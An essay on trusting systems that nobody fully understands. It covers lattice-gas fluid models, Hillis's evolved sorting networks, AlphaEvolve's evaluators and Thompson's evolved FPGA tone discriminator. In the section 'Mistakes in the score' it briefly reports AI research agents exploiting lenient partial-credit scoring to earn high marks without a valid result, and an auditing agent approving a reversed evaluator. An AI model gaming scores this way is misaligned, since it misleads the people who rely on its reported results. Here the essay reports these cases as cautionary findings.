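In *Lattice Gas Hydrodynamics in Two and Three Dimensions*, Frisch, d'Humières and colleagues (1987) point out that engineers can test a shape in either a wind tunnel or a water tunnel if the flow is much slower than sound and the Reynolds number is the same. (The Reynolds number is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by the viscosity.) Air and water have very different molecules, so a fluid's large-scale behaviour is insensitive to most of what its molecules do. The form of the flow equations depends on which quantities the collisions conserve and on how symmetrical the particles' surroundings are. The remaining details only set constants such as the viscosity.

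Wolfram (1986), in *Cellular Automaton Fluids 1*, calculated how those details affect viscosity when particles occupy one link in six. With one set of collision rules, the viscosity was about 0.86 in grid units. Allowing more kinds of collision lowered it to 0.47. The second fluid is runnier, but it obeys equations of the same form.

Collisions make this possible by scrambling the particles. Using an approximation that ignores correlations between particles about to collide, Wolfram showed that most irregularities in their directions die away exponentially and only the conserved quantities remain. The number of particles in a small region and their total momentum are then enough to predict its average behaviour. The argument assumes that one gas behaves like the average of many similar gases, which Wolfram admitted nobody had firmly established for most practical systems. So the inventors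 had a good part of a reductionist understanding, because they could derive the large-scale equations from the rules for single particles, even though they lacked a complete theory of their model.

### Why the square grid gave the wrong flow

In the 1970s, the French physicists Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau developed an earlier lattice gas on a square grid. Its particles could move in four directions, and pairs that met head-on turned through 90 degrees. The physicists wanted the simplest possible model of molecular motion to study questions in statistical physics, and were not trying to simulate flow in general. Collisions in their model conserve particle number and momentum, as they do on the hexagonal grid, but the gas still doesn't flow properly. It behaves differently along the grid lines and along the diagonals, whereas water in a wide tank has no preferred direction.

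A short calculation shows the fault. Each particle has a velocity $(e_x, e_y)$ of length 1. The momentum a particle carries across a line depends on two components of its velocity, one for the momentum and one for how fast it crosses. Convection depends on the square of the flow's velocity, which brings in two more components because a current changes how many particles move in each direction. The equations therefore contain sums over all the allowed directions of products of four components. The two sums that matter are $\sum e_x^4$ and $\sum e_x^2 e_y^2$.

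Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. A particle's velocity along the new x-axis is $(e_x+e_y)/\sqrt{2}$. On both grids $\sum e_y^4$ equals $\sum e_x^4$, and the terms with odd powers cancel, so the new sum of fourth powers is

$$\sum \left(\frac{e_x+e_y}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum e_x^4 + 3\sum e_x^2 e_y^2\right).$$

If the fluid is to behave the same way along the new axis as along the old one, this has to equal $\sum e_x^4$. That happens only if

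$$\sum e_x^4 = 3\sum e_x^2 e_y^2.$$

A grid that passes this test at 45 degrees also passes at every other angle.

On the square grid the four velocities are $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$. The sum of $v_x^4$ over them is 2, and the sum of $v_x^2 v_y^2$ is 0 because every velocity has a zero component. Turning the axes by 45° cuts the first sum from 2 to 1, so the square grid fails the requirement that the sum be the same for any choice of axes.

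On the hexagonal grid, the six velocities are $(\pm 1, 0)$ and the four combinations of $\pm\frac{1}{2}$ with $\pm\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}$. The first sum is $2 + 4 \times \frac{1}{16} = \frac{9}{4}$, and the second is $4 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$. The first is three times the second, so the hexagonal grid passes.

| Grid | $\sum e_x^4$ | $\sum e_x^2 e_y^2$ | Three times the second sum | Same in every direction? |
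|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hexagonal | 9/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 | Yes |

The square grid gives zero because a particle moving along a row has no sideways velocity, so it cannot carry its momentum into the next row. Head-on collisions do not change the row's total momentum either. A fast row of fluid therefore never drags a slower neighbour along, whereas a fast layer of water would.

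Sound waves are less demanding, because their speed depends on sums of products of only two components, and those sums are the same in every direction on both grids. Someone who tested the square model with sound waves could easily have thought it was correct in every other respect. Yves Pomeau watched pulses of sound pass through one another in a square-grid simulation at MIT, and Yepez reports that this inspired him. Even sound is not quite right on a square grid, though. Wolfram notes that it fades at different rates in different directions, and that the effective viscosity can be negative.

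Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau published the hexagonal model in 1986, more than a decade after the first paper on the square model. Rothman and Zaleski trace its key idea to the theory of crystals. Landau and Lifshitz had noted in a well-known physics textbook that a hexagonal crystal is equally elastic in every direction within one plane, and the sums that describe momentum in a lattice gas follow the same symmetry rules as a crystal's elasticity.

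### What the two conservation laws leave out

Hillis said the simple facts sufficient to reproduce a fluid's large-scale behaviour were conservation of energy and conservation of particle number. In the hexagonal model these are one law. Every particle has the same mass and speed, so the total energy is the number of particles times a constant, and Frisch and colleagues treat the two as indistinguishable.

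Conserving particle number alone would not produce a whirlpool. Wolfram worked out that a few marked particles, fixed in number but exchanging momentum with the particles around them, obey the diffusion equation and spread out like ink in still water. Hillis may just have left momentum off his list, since he also wrote that the particles collide like billiard balls, which conserve momentum. But the claim would still be wrong with momentum added, because the square grid conserves both particle number and momentum and gives the wrong flow.

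A lattice gas can also conserve a quantity that a real fluid does not. Suppose that head-on collisions are the only kind on the hexagonal grid. Each one replaces two particles moving in opposite directions with two moving in opposite directions along another axis. So for each of the grid's three axes, the number of particles moving one way minus the number moving the other never changes. Momentum in a plane accounts for only two of these three conserved differences. The third is the extra quantity, and three-way collisions stop it from being conserved. *Discrete Fluids* reports that no whirlpool formed when researchers at Los Alamos simulated flow past a plate without the three-way rule.

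A patient tinkerer might still have found the two-dimensional model by trial and error. The square and hexagonal grids are the most symmetrical in the plane, and anyone who compared simulated flow on both with real water would probably have preferred the hexagonal one.

A suitable grid would have been much harder to find by luck in three dimensions. Wolfram checked the most symmetrical three-dimensional grids with links between nearest neighbours, and none of them met the symmetry condition. The twelve directions from the centre of an icosahedron to its corners would meet it, but icosahedra cannot fill space without gaps. A four-dimensional grid with 24 links at each point does meet it, so one solution was to run the simulation on a slice of that grid one point thick. *Isometric Collision Rules for the Four-Dimensional FCHC Lattice Gas* (Henon, 1987) gives collision rules for the 16,777,216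 possible arrangements of arriving particles. It uses the symmetries of the grid to sort the possible values of their total momentum into 12 classes, each with its own short list of permitted collisions. It is hard to imagine anyone arriving at this scheme without knowing the symmetry condition.

Nobody had to solve the equations for the flow, but somebody had to work out what properties the particles needed to flow at all. Physicists could do this because they already had the large-scale equations and could check a grid against them on paper. Someone choosing simplified neurons would have no such equations of thought to check them against.

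### Faults that remained, and lattice Boltzmann methods

Even the hexagonal model gets convection wrong by a factor that depends on density. If $f$ is the fraction of links that particles occupy, Wolfram's approximation gives the factor as

$$g = \frac{1-2f}{2(1-f)}.$$

In a real fluid, a whirlpool drifts at the speed of the surrounding current, so the factor is exactly 1. On a grid with one link in six occupied, the factor is 0.4, so the whirlpool drifts at 40 per cent of the current's speed. The factor falls to 0.25 when one link in three is occupied, and to zero when the grid is half full and the current doesn't carry the whirlpool at all.

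The factor differs from 1 because the particles have a fixed set of velocities relative to the grid, so the gas obeys different laws when all of it is moving. Users can correct for this by rescaling the velocity if the density is nearly uniform. A related fault is that the pressure depends on the fluid's speed as well as its density. *Discrete Fluids* gives this as one reason why nobody had yet compared the results in detail with conventional simulations, which would first have needed changing to include the same dependence on speed.

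Physicists later found three more spurious conserved quantities in the hexagonal model that three-way collisions do not remove. They arise because particles can hop only between neighbouring points. If enough of these quantities are present, the flow no longer satisfies the Navier-Stokes equations.

In the late 1980s researchers began to replace the particles with probabilities. A lattice Boltzmann method stores the probability that a particle occupies a link, as a decimal number, whereas a lattice gas records only whether one does. This removes the random noise that takes a lot of computation to average out in a lattice gas, but it also discards the correlations between particles.

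A further change corrected the faulty convection and pressure. In the newer versions, each step moves the probabilities towards equilibrium values that the programmer chooses. Yepez describes how researchers started from the equations they wanted and worked back to a formula for those values that removed the large-scale anomalies. The improvement therefore came from using more knowledge of fluids, although researchers still had to run the program to see a particular flow.

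A lattice Boltzmann program can produce probabilities below zero or above one, and the errors may then spread until the simulation fails. A lattice gas cannot fail this way, because it only moves bits around. By 1999 Yepez nevertheless considered lattice Boltzmann methods a useful contribution to high-performance computing, and in one comparison they were about as efficient as an established technique. He thought the original lattice gases were most useful for fluids with more than one phase, and that they had no high-level competitor for mixtures of oil, water and a soap-like surfactant. Engineers still use lattice Boltzmann methods today, alongside programs that solve the fluid equations more directly.

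### Whether the turbulence was indistinguishable

Hillis wrote that experiments with the hexagonal model had produced turbulence "indistinguishable from the behavior of real fluids". The evidence at the time supported a more modest claim. *Discrete Fluids*, which appeared shortly before his essay, describes whirlpools that form, grow and break away behind obstacles as the Reynolds number rises, followed by irregular wakes. But the accompanying summary of results claims only "qualitatively correct fluid behavior", says that precise comparisons with other methods remain to be done, and acknowledges that most specialists in fluid dynamics were still sceptical.

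The first precise tests came just in time to be included in a note at the end. Leo Kadanoff, Guy McNamara and Gianluigi Zanetti had simulated flow along a two-dimensional channel. The velocity followed the expected curve from wall to wall, the relation between pressure and density matched theory to better than 1 per cent, and the viscosity changed with the width of the channel as theory predicted. These results were impressive for such a simple model, but they matched the theory of smooth flow in a two-dimensional fluid, which is far from matching turbulent water.

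Turbulence was one of the model's weaknesses. Yepez puts a typical simulation at about a billion particles, while a drop of water contains more than a trillion times as many molecules. He concludes that lattice gases fail to capture turbulence adequately within large-scale flows because computers lack the memory. "Indistinguishable" was probably a fair description for someone looking at pictures of the wake behind a plate, but nobody had shown it by measurement.

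Yepez's experience also shows how the theory helped once the model existed. His simulations agreed well with his predictions only after many failed attempts, in which he corrected errors in both the programs and the mathematics. By the end he knew quite precisely how slow and how nearly uniform the gas had to be at the start. He could not have learned those limits from watching a few successful runs. Outside them, the particles still hopped and collided by the same rules but no longer behaved like a fluid.

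## Sorting programs produced by simulated evolution

Hillis thought evolution might be a better example than fluids, because physics is an unusually exact science. Biologists could explain why flying animals have light bones, but not why some animals evolved flight and others did not. Even so, Hillis knew enough about inheritance and selection to breed his sorting programs. He could not explain the programs, but they are easy to trust because a short test can prove that such a program is correct.

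### A network for four numbers

Hillis's programs were sorting networks. A sorting network is a list of comparators, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The list stays the same whatever the numbers are, so a designer chooses only which positions to compare and in what order. Short lists are valuable because engineers use these networks in sorting programs and switching circuits.

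A sorting network for four numbers needs five comparators. The table shows how a network from Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* sorts the list 4, 2, 3, 1 and then a list of zeros and ones.

| Positions compared | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
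| 1 and 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

It is easy to see why this network always works. The first two comparators put the smaller number of each pair in positions 1 and 2 and the larger in positions 3 and 4. Comparing positions 1 and 2 then finds the smallest number, and comparing positions 3 and 4 finds the largest. The last comparator puts the middle two in order. This is a complete reductionist understanding of a very small program, and Hillis had no such understanding of the networks he evolved to sort 16 numbers.

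### Breeding networks for 16 numbers

People had repeatedly been wrong about how many comparators it takes to sort 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method that used 65, and conjectured that this was the minimum. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63, which many people again took to be the best possible. In 1969 Shapiro found one with 62, and later that year Green designed one with 60.

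*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes an attempt to evolve a sorting network as good as Green's. Hillis bred short networks and selected those that sorted best. He chose this over breeding only working networks and selecting the shortest because almost any change to a working network breaks it.

Each individual had 15 pairs of chromosomes, strings of numbers that specified which positions to compare. Where the two chromosomes in a pair agreed, the network got one comparator, and where they differed, it got two, so a network could have between 60 and 120 comparators. Hillis chose 60 as the minimum so that evolution could match Green's 60-comparator network. A run could therefore beat Green only by producing a network with at least one unnecessary comparator.

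He also started evolution from human work that made up more than half of a good network. Most of the best human designs began with the same 32 comparators, so he put those into every individual and filled in the rest at random. In Green's network, the first 32 comparators reduce the possible arrangements of zeros and ones from 65,536 to 168.

Hillis simulated a population of 65,536 sorting networks. In each generation, he tested every network on a random sample of lists and scored it by the percentage it sorted correctly. Only the better-scoring half of the population bred. For crossover, Hillis cut each pair of chromosomes at a random point and joined the beginning of one to the end of the other. He then mutated about one site in a thousand. The networks occupied a grid whose opposite edges were joined. They mated with near neighbours, and their offspring replaced them.

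After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators. This only equalled the 1962 result, even though evolution had started with the first comparisons from the best designs of 1969.

### Repairing a stalled run

In 1988, Hillis doubted that he could fix a run that produced no working programs. By 1990, however, he had dealt with a milder failure, in which runs produced working networks and then stopped improving. He examined the runs in detail and found two causes.

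One cause was that populations settled on a fairly good network that they could not improve without first making it worse. Where several equally good networks had evolved, each took over its own area of the grid, and crosses between neighbouring kinds did not survive. The other cause was that the tests had become too easy. After the first few generations, nearly all the viable networks passed most of them, so the scores gave little indication of which networks were better.

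Hillis tried changing the tests over time and from place to place, but got his most interesting results by letting the tests evolve too. He added to the same grid a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and scored a point for every list that the network at its location failed to sort. Whenever an imperfect network became common, parasites evolved to expose its faults, which gave other networks a chance to spread.

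Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites kept changing even after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computing, because the surviving tests were hard and each network had to be run on only a few. The best network now had 61 comparators, which beat Shapiro's 62 but not Green's 60.

Hillis made this improvement by understanding the evolutionary process. He studied how networks spread through the population and how often they passed their tests, and he drew on the biologist W. D. Hamilton's argument that parasites can help keep their hosts genetically diverse. He never needed to know why a particular comparator belonged in a particular network.

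His experience therefore suggests that his 1988 remark was too pessimistic, although a stalled run leaves much more to study than one that never produces anything. However, he also wrote that people did not understand very well which problems suit simulated evolution. His knowledge of the process would not have helped him much to repair a faulty network by hand, so he would probably have had to breed another one.

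### Why 65,536 tests are enough

A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will correctly sort any list. Computer scientists call this the zero-one principle, and the table above contains most of the proof.

Suppose a network fails on some list by putting a 3 ahead of a 2. The four-number network without its last comparator does this to the list 4, 2, 3, 1. If we replace every number above 2 with a one and every other number with a zero, and run the network again, the zeros and ones end up at each step where the numbers they replaced did, because each comparator still puts the smaller value first (and a tie makes no difference). So a one comes out ahead of a zero. Any network that fails on some list must therefore also fail on a list of zeros and ones, which means that a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list of numbers.

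Sixteen different numbers can appear in almost 21 trillion orders, but there are only $2^{16}$ = 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones, and a computer can try them all in a moment. Anyone who tests an evolved network on all these lists and finds no failures has proved that it works, without understanding how it works any better than Hillis did.

The check has to include every list of zeros and ones. Without its last comparator, the four-number network still sorts 14 of the 16 lists, but it fails on a third of the possible orders of four different numbers. According to Wolfram Science, allowing a network to fail on even one list of zeros and ones greatly reduces the number of comparators it needs. A search for short networks will therefore tend to find ones with rare faults. If a 16-number network fails on only one of the 65,536 lists, it has a better than 98 per cent chance of passing a thousand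 random tests. Hillis could therefore use random samples to guide evolution but could not have used them to prove that the winning network always sorts correctly.

This kind of proof needs a complete specification and an exhaustive check that is fast enough to run. "The numbers come out in order" is a complete specification because comparators only swap numbers, so they cannot lose or add any. The check is fast for 16 numbers, but each extra number doubles the work. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reported that a program took about 8 to 15 seconds to check a 31-number network on more than two billion lists. At that rate, checking a 64-number network would take over 2,000 years.

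The proof also depends on knowing that the program under test is a sorting network. The zero-one principle applies to sorting networks because they only compare and swap values in a fixed order. A program that counted the zeros in a list, wrote out that many zeros and filled the remaining places with ones would pass all 65,536 tests, but it would fail on lists of other numbers. Someone had to understand the parts of sorting networks well enough to prove a theorem about every network made from them, even if nobody understands how the parts of one evolved network work together. The theorem is about the list of comparisons, so it would not cover evolved hardware whose behaviour depends on the physical chip.

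The control claim is therefore wrong about prediction and trust for sorting networks. People can predict exactly what an evolved network will do with any list, although they may not be able to explain or repair it. An intelligent machine would be much harder to predict, because it has no specification as complete as "put the list in order" and could meet situations that nobody had listed.

### What analysis added

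Running a network can show that it works, but not that it is the shortest possible. To prove that, mathematicians had to rule out every shorter network, which they have done only for small networks.

By 1966, Floyd and Knuth had established the fewest comparators needed to sort up to eight numbers. In *Sorting nine inputs requires twenty-five comparisons*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2016) used a computer to prove that 24 comparators cannot sort nine numbers. This result implied that two older networks were optimal: a 1964 network that sorts nine numbers with 25 comparators, and a 1969 network that sorts ten with 29. In 2020, Jannis Harder proved that 11 numbers need 35 comparators and 12 need 39, and a formally verified program checked his proof. As of August 2026, the problem list *Optimal sorting networks* still listed the case of 13 numbers as unsettled.

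Nobody knows whether Green's network is the smallest possible for 16 numbers. *Optimal size* lists older proofs that any such network needs at least 51 comparators, and later 53. A rule that Van Voorhis published in 1972 implies that each step from 12 numbers up to 16 adds at least four comparators, which, combined with Harder's result, raises the minimum to 55. By April 2025 Dobbelaere had raised it to 57, so the smallest network has between 57 and 60 comparators. *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, records the conjecture that the answer is 60.

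Dobbelaere's evolutionary search program, SorterHunter, matched human designers by finding a 60-comparator network for 16 numbers. For 24 to 29 numbers, it beat the standard method of merging smaller networks. Dobbelaere noticed that the last three layers (groups of comparators that can run at once) of his 60-comparator network are identical to Green's. In the last four layers of a network for 30 numbers, the comparators join positions 15, 7, 3 and 1 apart, a pattern he recognised from a family of networks published in 1992. People can thus gain some mechanistic understanding of an evolved network after it has been shown to work, but they can rely on the network without that understanding.

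### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

Researchers at Google DeepMind later applied a similar method to a much wider range of problems. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which large language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve it. As in Hillis's experiment, the next generation comes from the better-scoring programs. But Hillis's mutations were random, while a language model's changes reflect what it has learned from human code and any advice from the user. The user normally also supplies the evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate.

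Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. When they only wanted a good mathematical object, such as a graph (a set of points joined by links) or a tight packing of shapes, they had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for one. Each program had a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. The search programs were themselves hard to interpret, which added another layer that nobody could easily explain. People could still inspect the objects the programs found, and one of these objects inspired a separate mathematical paper.

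AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications of individual numbers, where the obvious method takes eight. Applying his method twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 49. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a search procedure evolved by AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to arrive at the changes behind the procedure. One can check the result without the search procedure, by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with those in the definition of matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have since found a 48-multiplication version that does not require complex numbers.

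A finite check can also support a theorem about problems of every size, as the zero-one principle does for lists. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to study MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Earlier researchers had shown that guaranteeing a result at least 98.83 per cent as good as the best is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no efficient method to do it. Proofs like this use a "gadget", a recipe for turning a small piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of the new one. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points, in which some links count up to 1,429 times as much as others. The researchers verified the gadget and used existing theory to prove that guaranteeing 98.7 per cent is also NP-hard.

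Checking large gadgets was slow, so AlphaEvolve also evolved a checking program that ran 10,000 times faster. Nagda and colleagues used it during the search but verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, so the theorem does not depend on an unverified evolved checker.

Other work relied more on human theory. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, studied how the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows with $n$. It grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and nobody knows the exact value of $\omega$. They lowered the best proven upper limit on $\omega$ from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They started from an established technique, restated its central optimization problem so that they could solve larger cases, and designed a new algorithm for it. AlphaEvolve then refined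 the algorithm.

How hard it is to write an evaluator depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare one of their mathematical problems, many of which came with a natural score. They found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results, and that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when small improvements did not lead smoothly towards a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. The experts had to learn in considerable detail what would count as a solution, although they did not have to explain how it worked.

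### Mistakes in the score

Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* is an AI research agent that can choose a problem, write its own evaluator and search for a solution. In one run it looked for a 31-number sorting network with fewer than 180 comparators. The record network was made by removing one position from the best 32-number network, so there seemed to be room for improvement.

One of its searches rediscovered part of Hillis's method. It kept 1,024 test patterns that earlier candidates had failed and tried every new candidate on those first, which raised its speed from about 52,000 to 300,000 candidates a second on each processor core. Another search kept the first 60 comparators fixed and rearranged 119 more. Its best arrangement would have beaten the record by one comparator, but it still failed to sort one of the 28,024 patterns that the fixed part had left unsorted. The run ended up tying the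 record of 180 comparators.

On other problems, Ganesan found that agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single iteration. In a search for a code to protect quantum information from errors, the evaluator gave partial credit to near misses. One agent scored 0.8127 with something that was not a working code, while the best confirmed code scored 0.80. Hillis also gave partial credit, but a faulty network could not have passed the full set of 65,536 tests afterwards.

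The sorting run also had an undetected mistake. Its test for whether a network sorted was exact, but the agent that wrote the evaluator had reversed the score for size, so that smaller networks scored lower. The record network of 180 comparators scored 0.45, while a correct network of 179 would have scored 0.36. A second agent audited the evaluator, described the scoring as the first agent had intended it, and approved it.

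## An evolved circuit that depended on the chip it evolved on

An evolved sorting network gives the same result on any working computer. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, gave up that guarantee when he evolved a circuit on a real chip and scored it only on its output voltage. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the circuit, which worked perfectly in his laboratory but relied on physical details of the chip that nobody had thought relevant. Thompson never fully explained how it worked.

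### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by writing bits into its memory. His had a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each of which could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. He used evolution to configure a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output. Configuring each cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

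The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for an engineer who can use a clock, or a capacitor that charges slowly enough to act as a timer. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done without them. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while the 1 kHz wave takes a thousandth of a second to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long.

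Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones (five of each frequency, in random order) and measured the output. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer bred the other 49 strings of that generation, favouring parents with higher scores and mutating an average of 2.7 bits per string. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

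An integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If $i_t$ is its reading for tone $t$, $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz tones, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

The score rises with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, whichever tone gets the higher voltage. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are nearly equal, at 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, small effects in the measurement gave these useless circuits some credit, and evolution never progressed beyond them. An earlier measure, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, also failed. Thompson stresses that a score has to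 reward very small improvements.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. Thompson writes that later waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

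Thompson then looked for the parts that affected the circuit's performance. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He wrote a program that picked cells at random and held each one's result at a constant 0 or 1, keeping the change if the score did not fall. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so he also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit worse.

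Some of those 32 cells had no path by which their results could reach the output. Fixing one in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another at the bottom right ruined the circuit, although nothing used the result of that cell's function. Two working connections did pass through the cell, however. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

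The cells of an FPGA are amplifiers made of transistors. They act as logic gates if the designer follows certain rules, chiefly that signals may feed back only at set moments, such as the ticks of a clock. Thompson's circuit had no clock and was full of feedback. The score depended only on the output voltage, so useful analogue behaviour could raise it as much as logic could.

### Other temperatures, places and chips

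The circuit worked well on tones it had never received during evolution. Its output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every one below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, the output switched rapidly between the two voltages.

Temperature mattered more. The chip's case had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

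Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7 per cent lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations the population had fully recovered. When he moved the population back to the original corner, the former best circuit again did worse and another scored perfectly.

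These faults are milder than later accounts suggest. Thompson's own figures show that the circuit got slightly worse. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) says that it failed on another chip or another area of the same one. But an engineer who needed a reliable signal might well call a few false pulses a failure, and conventional chips usually tolerate temperature changes of about 60 degrees either way.

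Research of this kind nearly stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and the makers of other FPGAs kept their configuration formats secret. It resumed after enthusiasts worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, and the newer experiments produced worse failures. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one such chip and copied it to three others of the same model. It did not work on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, though the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. Even an oscillator they designed by hand varied by nearly 6 per cent across four chips, so part of the problem comes from unclocked circuits rather than evolution.

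When a circuit evolves, nobody chooses what it will depend on. Selection favors whatever raises the score during evaluation. The capacitances in one corner of one chip stayed the same for 5,000 generations, so a circuit lost nothing by relying on them. A sorting network can be tested exhaustively, but a physical circuit can't, because it is also affected by conditions such as its temperature, its power supply and its particular piece of silicon, and nobody has a complete list of them.

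### The case for leaving evolution unconstrained

Thompson could have avoided most of this by allowing only circuits that obeyed the rules of digital design. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains why he didn't. Human designers cannot track the detailed physics of every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit, so they split it into modules, restrict how the modules interact, and use a clock to stop brief electrical disturbances in one module from affecting the next. These rules make the designer's simplified model accurate. Evolution tries out real circuits and needs no model, so, the paper argues, the rules only exclude designs that might have been better.

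They had some evidence for this. A circuit with just 32 bits of memory and a few one-bit switches steered a robot away from walls, taking raw echoes from its sonar and driving its motors directly. Evolution had chosen which parts of the controller would follow a clock. Layzell reports that the experiment failed when Thompson forced every part to follow one. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes another circuit that evolved into a radio. In effect, it had acquired a sensor that no designer gave it. Bird thinks this could happen only because the experimenters had relaxed the usual constraints.

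Thompson and colleagues also expected evolution to produce some robustness without selecting for it. Mutation keeps scattering a population around its best design, so the population tends to settle on designs that most single mutations do little to harm. If a mutation has the same effect as a broken connection, the circuit will also tend to survive broken connections. But this protects only against faults that resemble mutations, so it doesn't protect against a rise in temperature.

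The argument also leaves out that the rules let a circuit keep working when its parts are replaced. Layzell's example is the BC109, a common transistor whose gain varies from 200 to 800 between individual parts. An engineer who knows the gain of a particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier will fail if someone swaps in another BC109. The standard design uses about four times as many extra components and works with any transistor whose gain is high enough. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Some of the silicon he saved would have let the circuit work on other chips.

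### What the analysis could and could not explain

Thompson and Layzell later tried to find out how the tone circuit worked. They first treated its cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, which let them draw a circuit diagram in three parts. When the input goes high, the logic cuts every feedback loop in two of the parts, and both become static within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The third part, which supplies the output, is also static. The input stays high for 50 microseconds if the tone is 10 kHz and for 500 if it is 1 kHz. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input's fall, the output is the right one for that pulse length, so something timed the pulse while the whole circuit appeared to be static.

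They found this hard to believe, so they checked it. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed a signal out from each feedback loop and built a detector for extremely short pulses from two cells, but saw no activity in either. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips could tell the tones apart. They also went back through the evolutionary run to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its predecessor, which did not respond.

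Thompson and Layzell did explain much of the rest. After a pulse, the first part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and the other two parts convert that difference into a steady output. They reproduced this conversion in simulation. It depends on precise delays in the connections between the parts, and the puzzling unconnected cells all lie on or next to those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. But they could not explain how the circuit times the pulse. They guessed that stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

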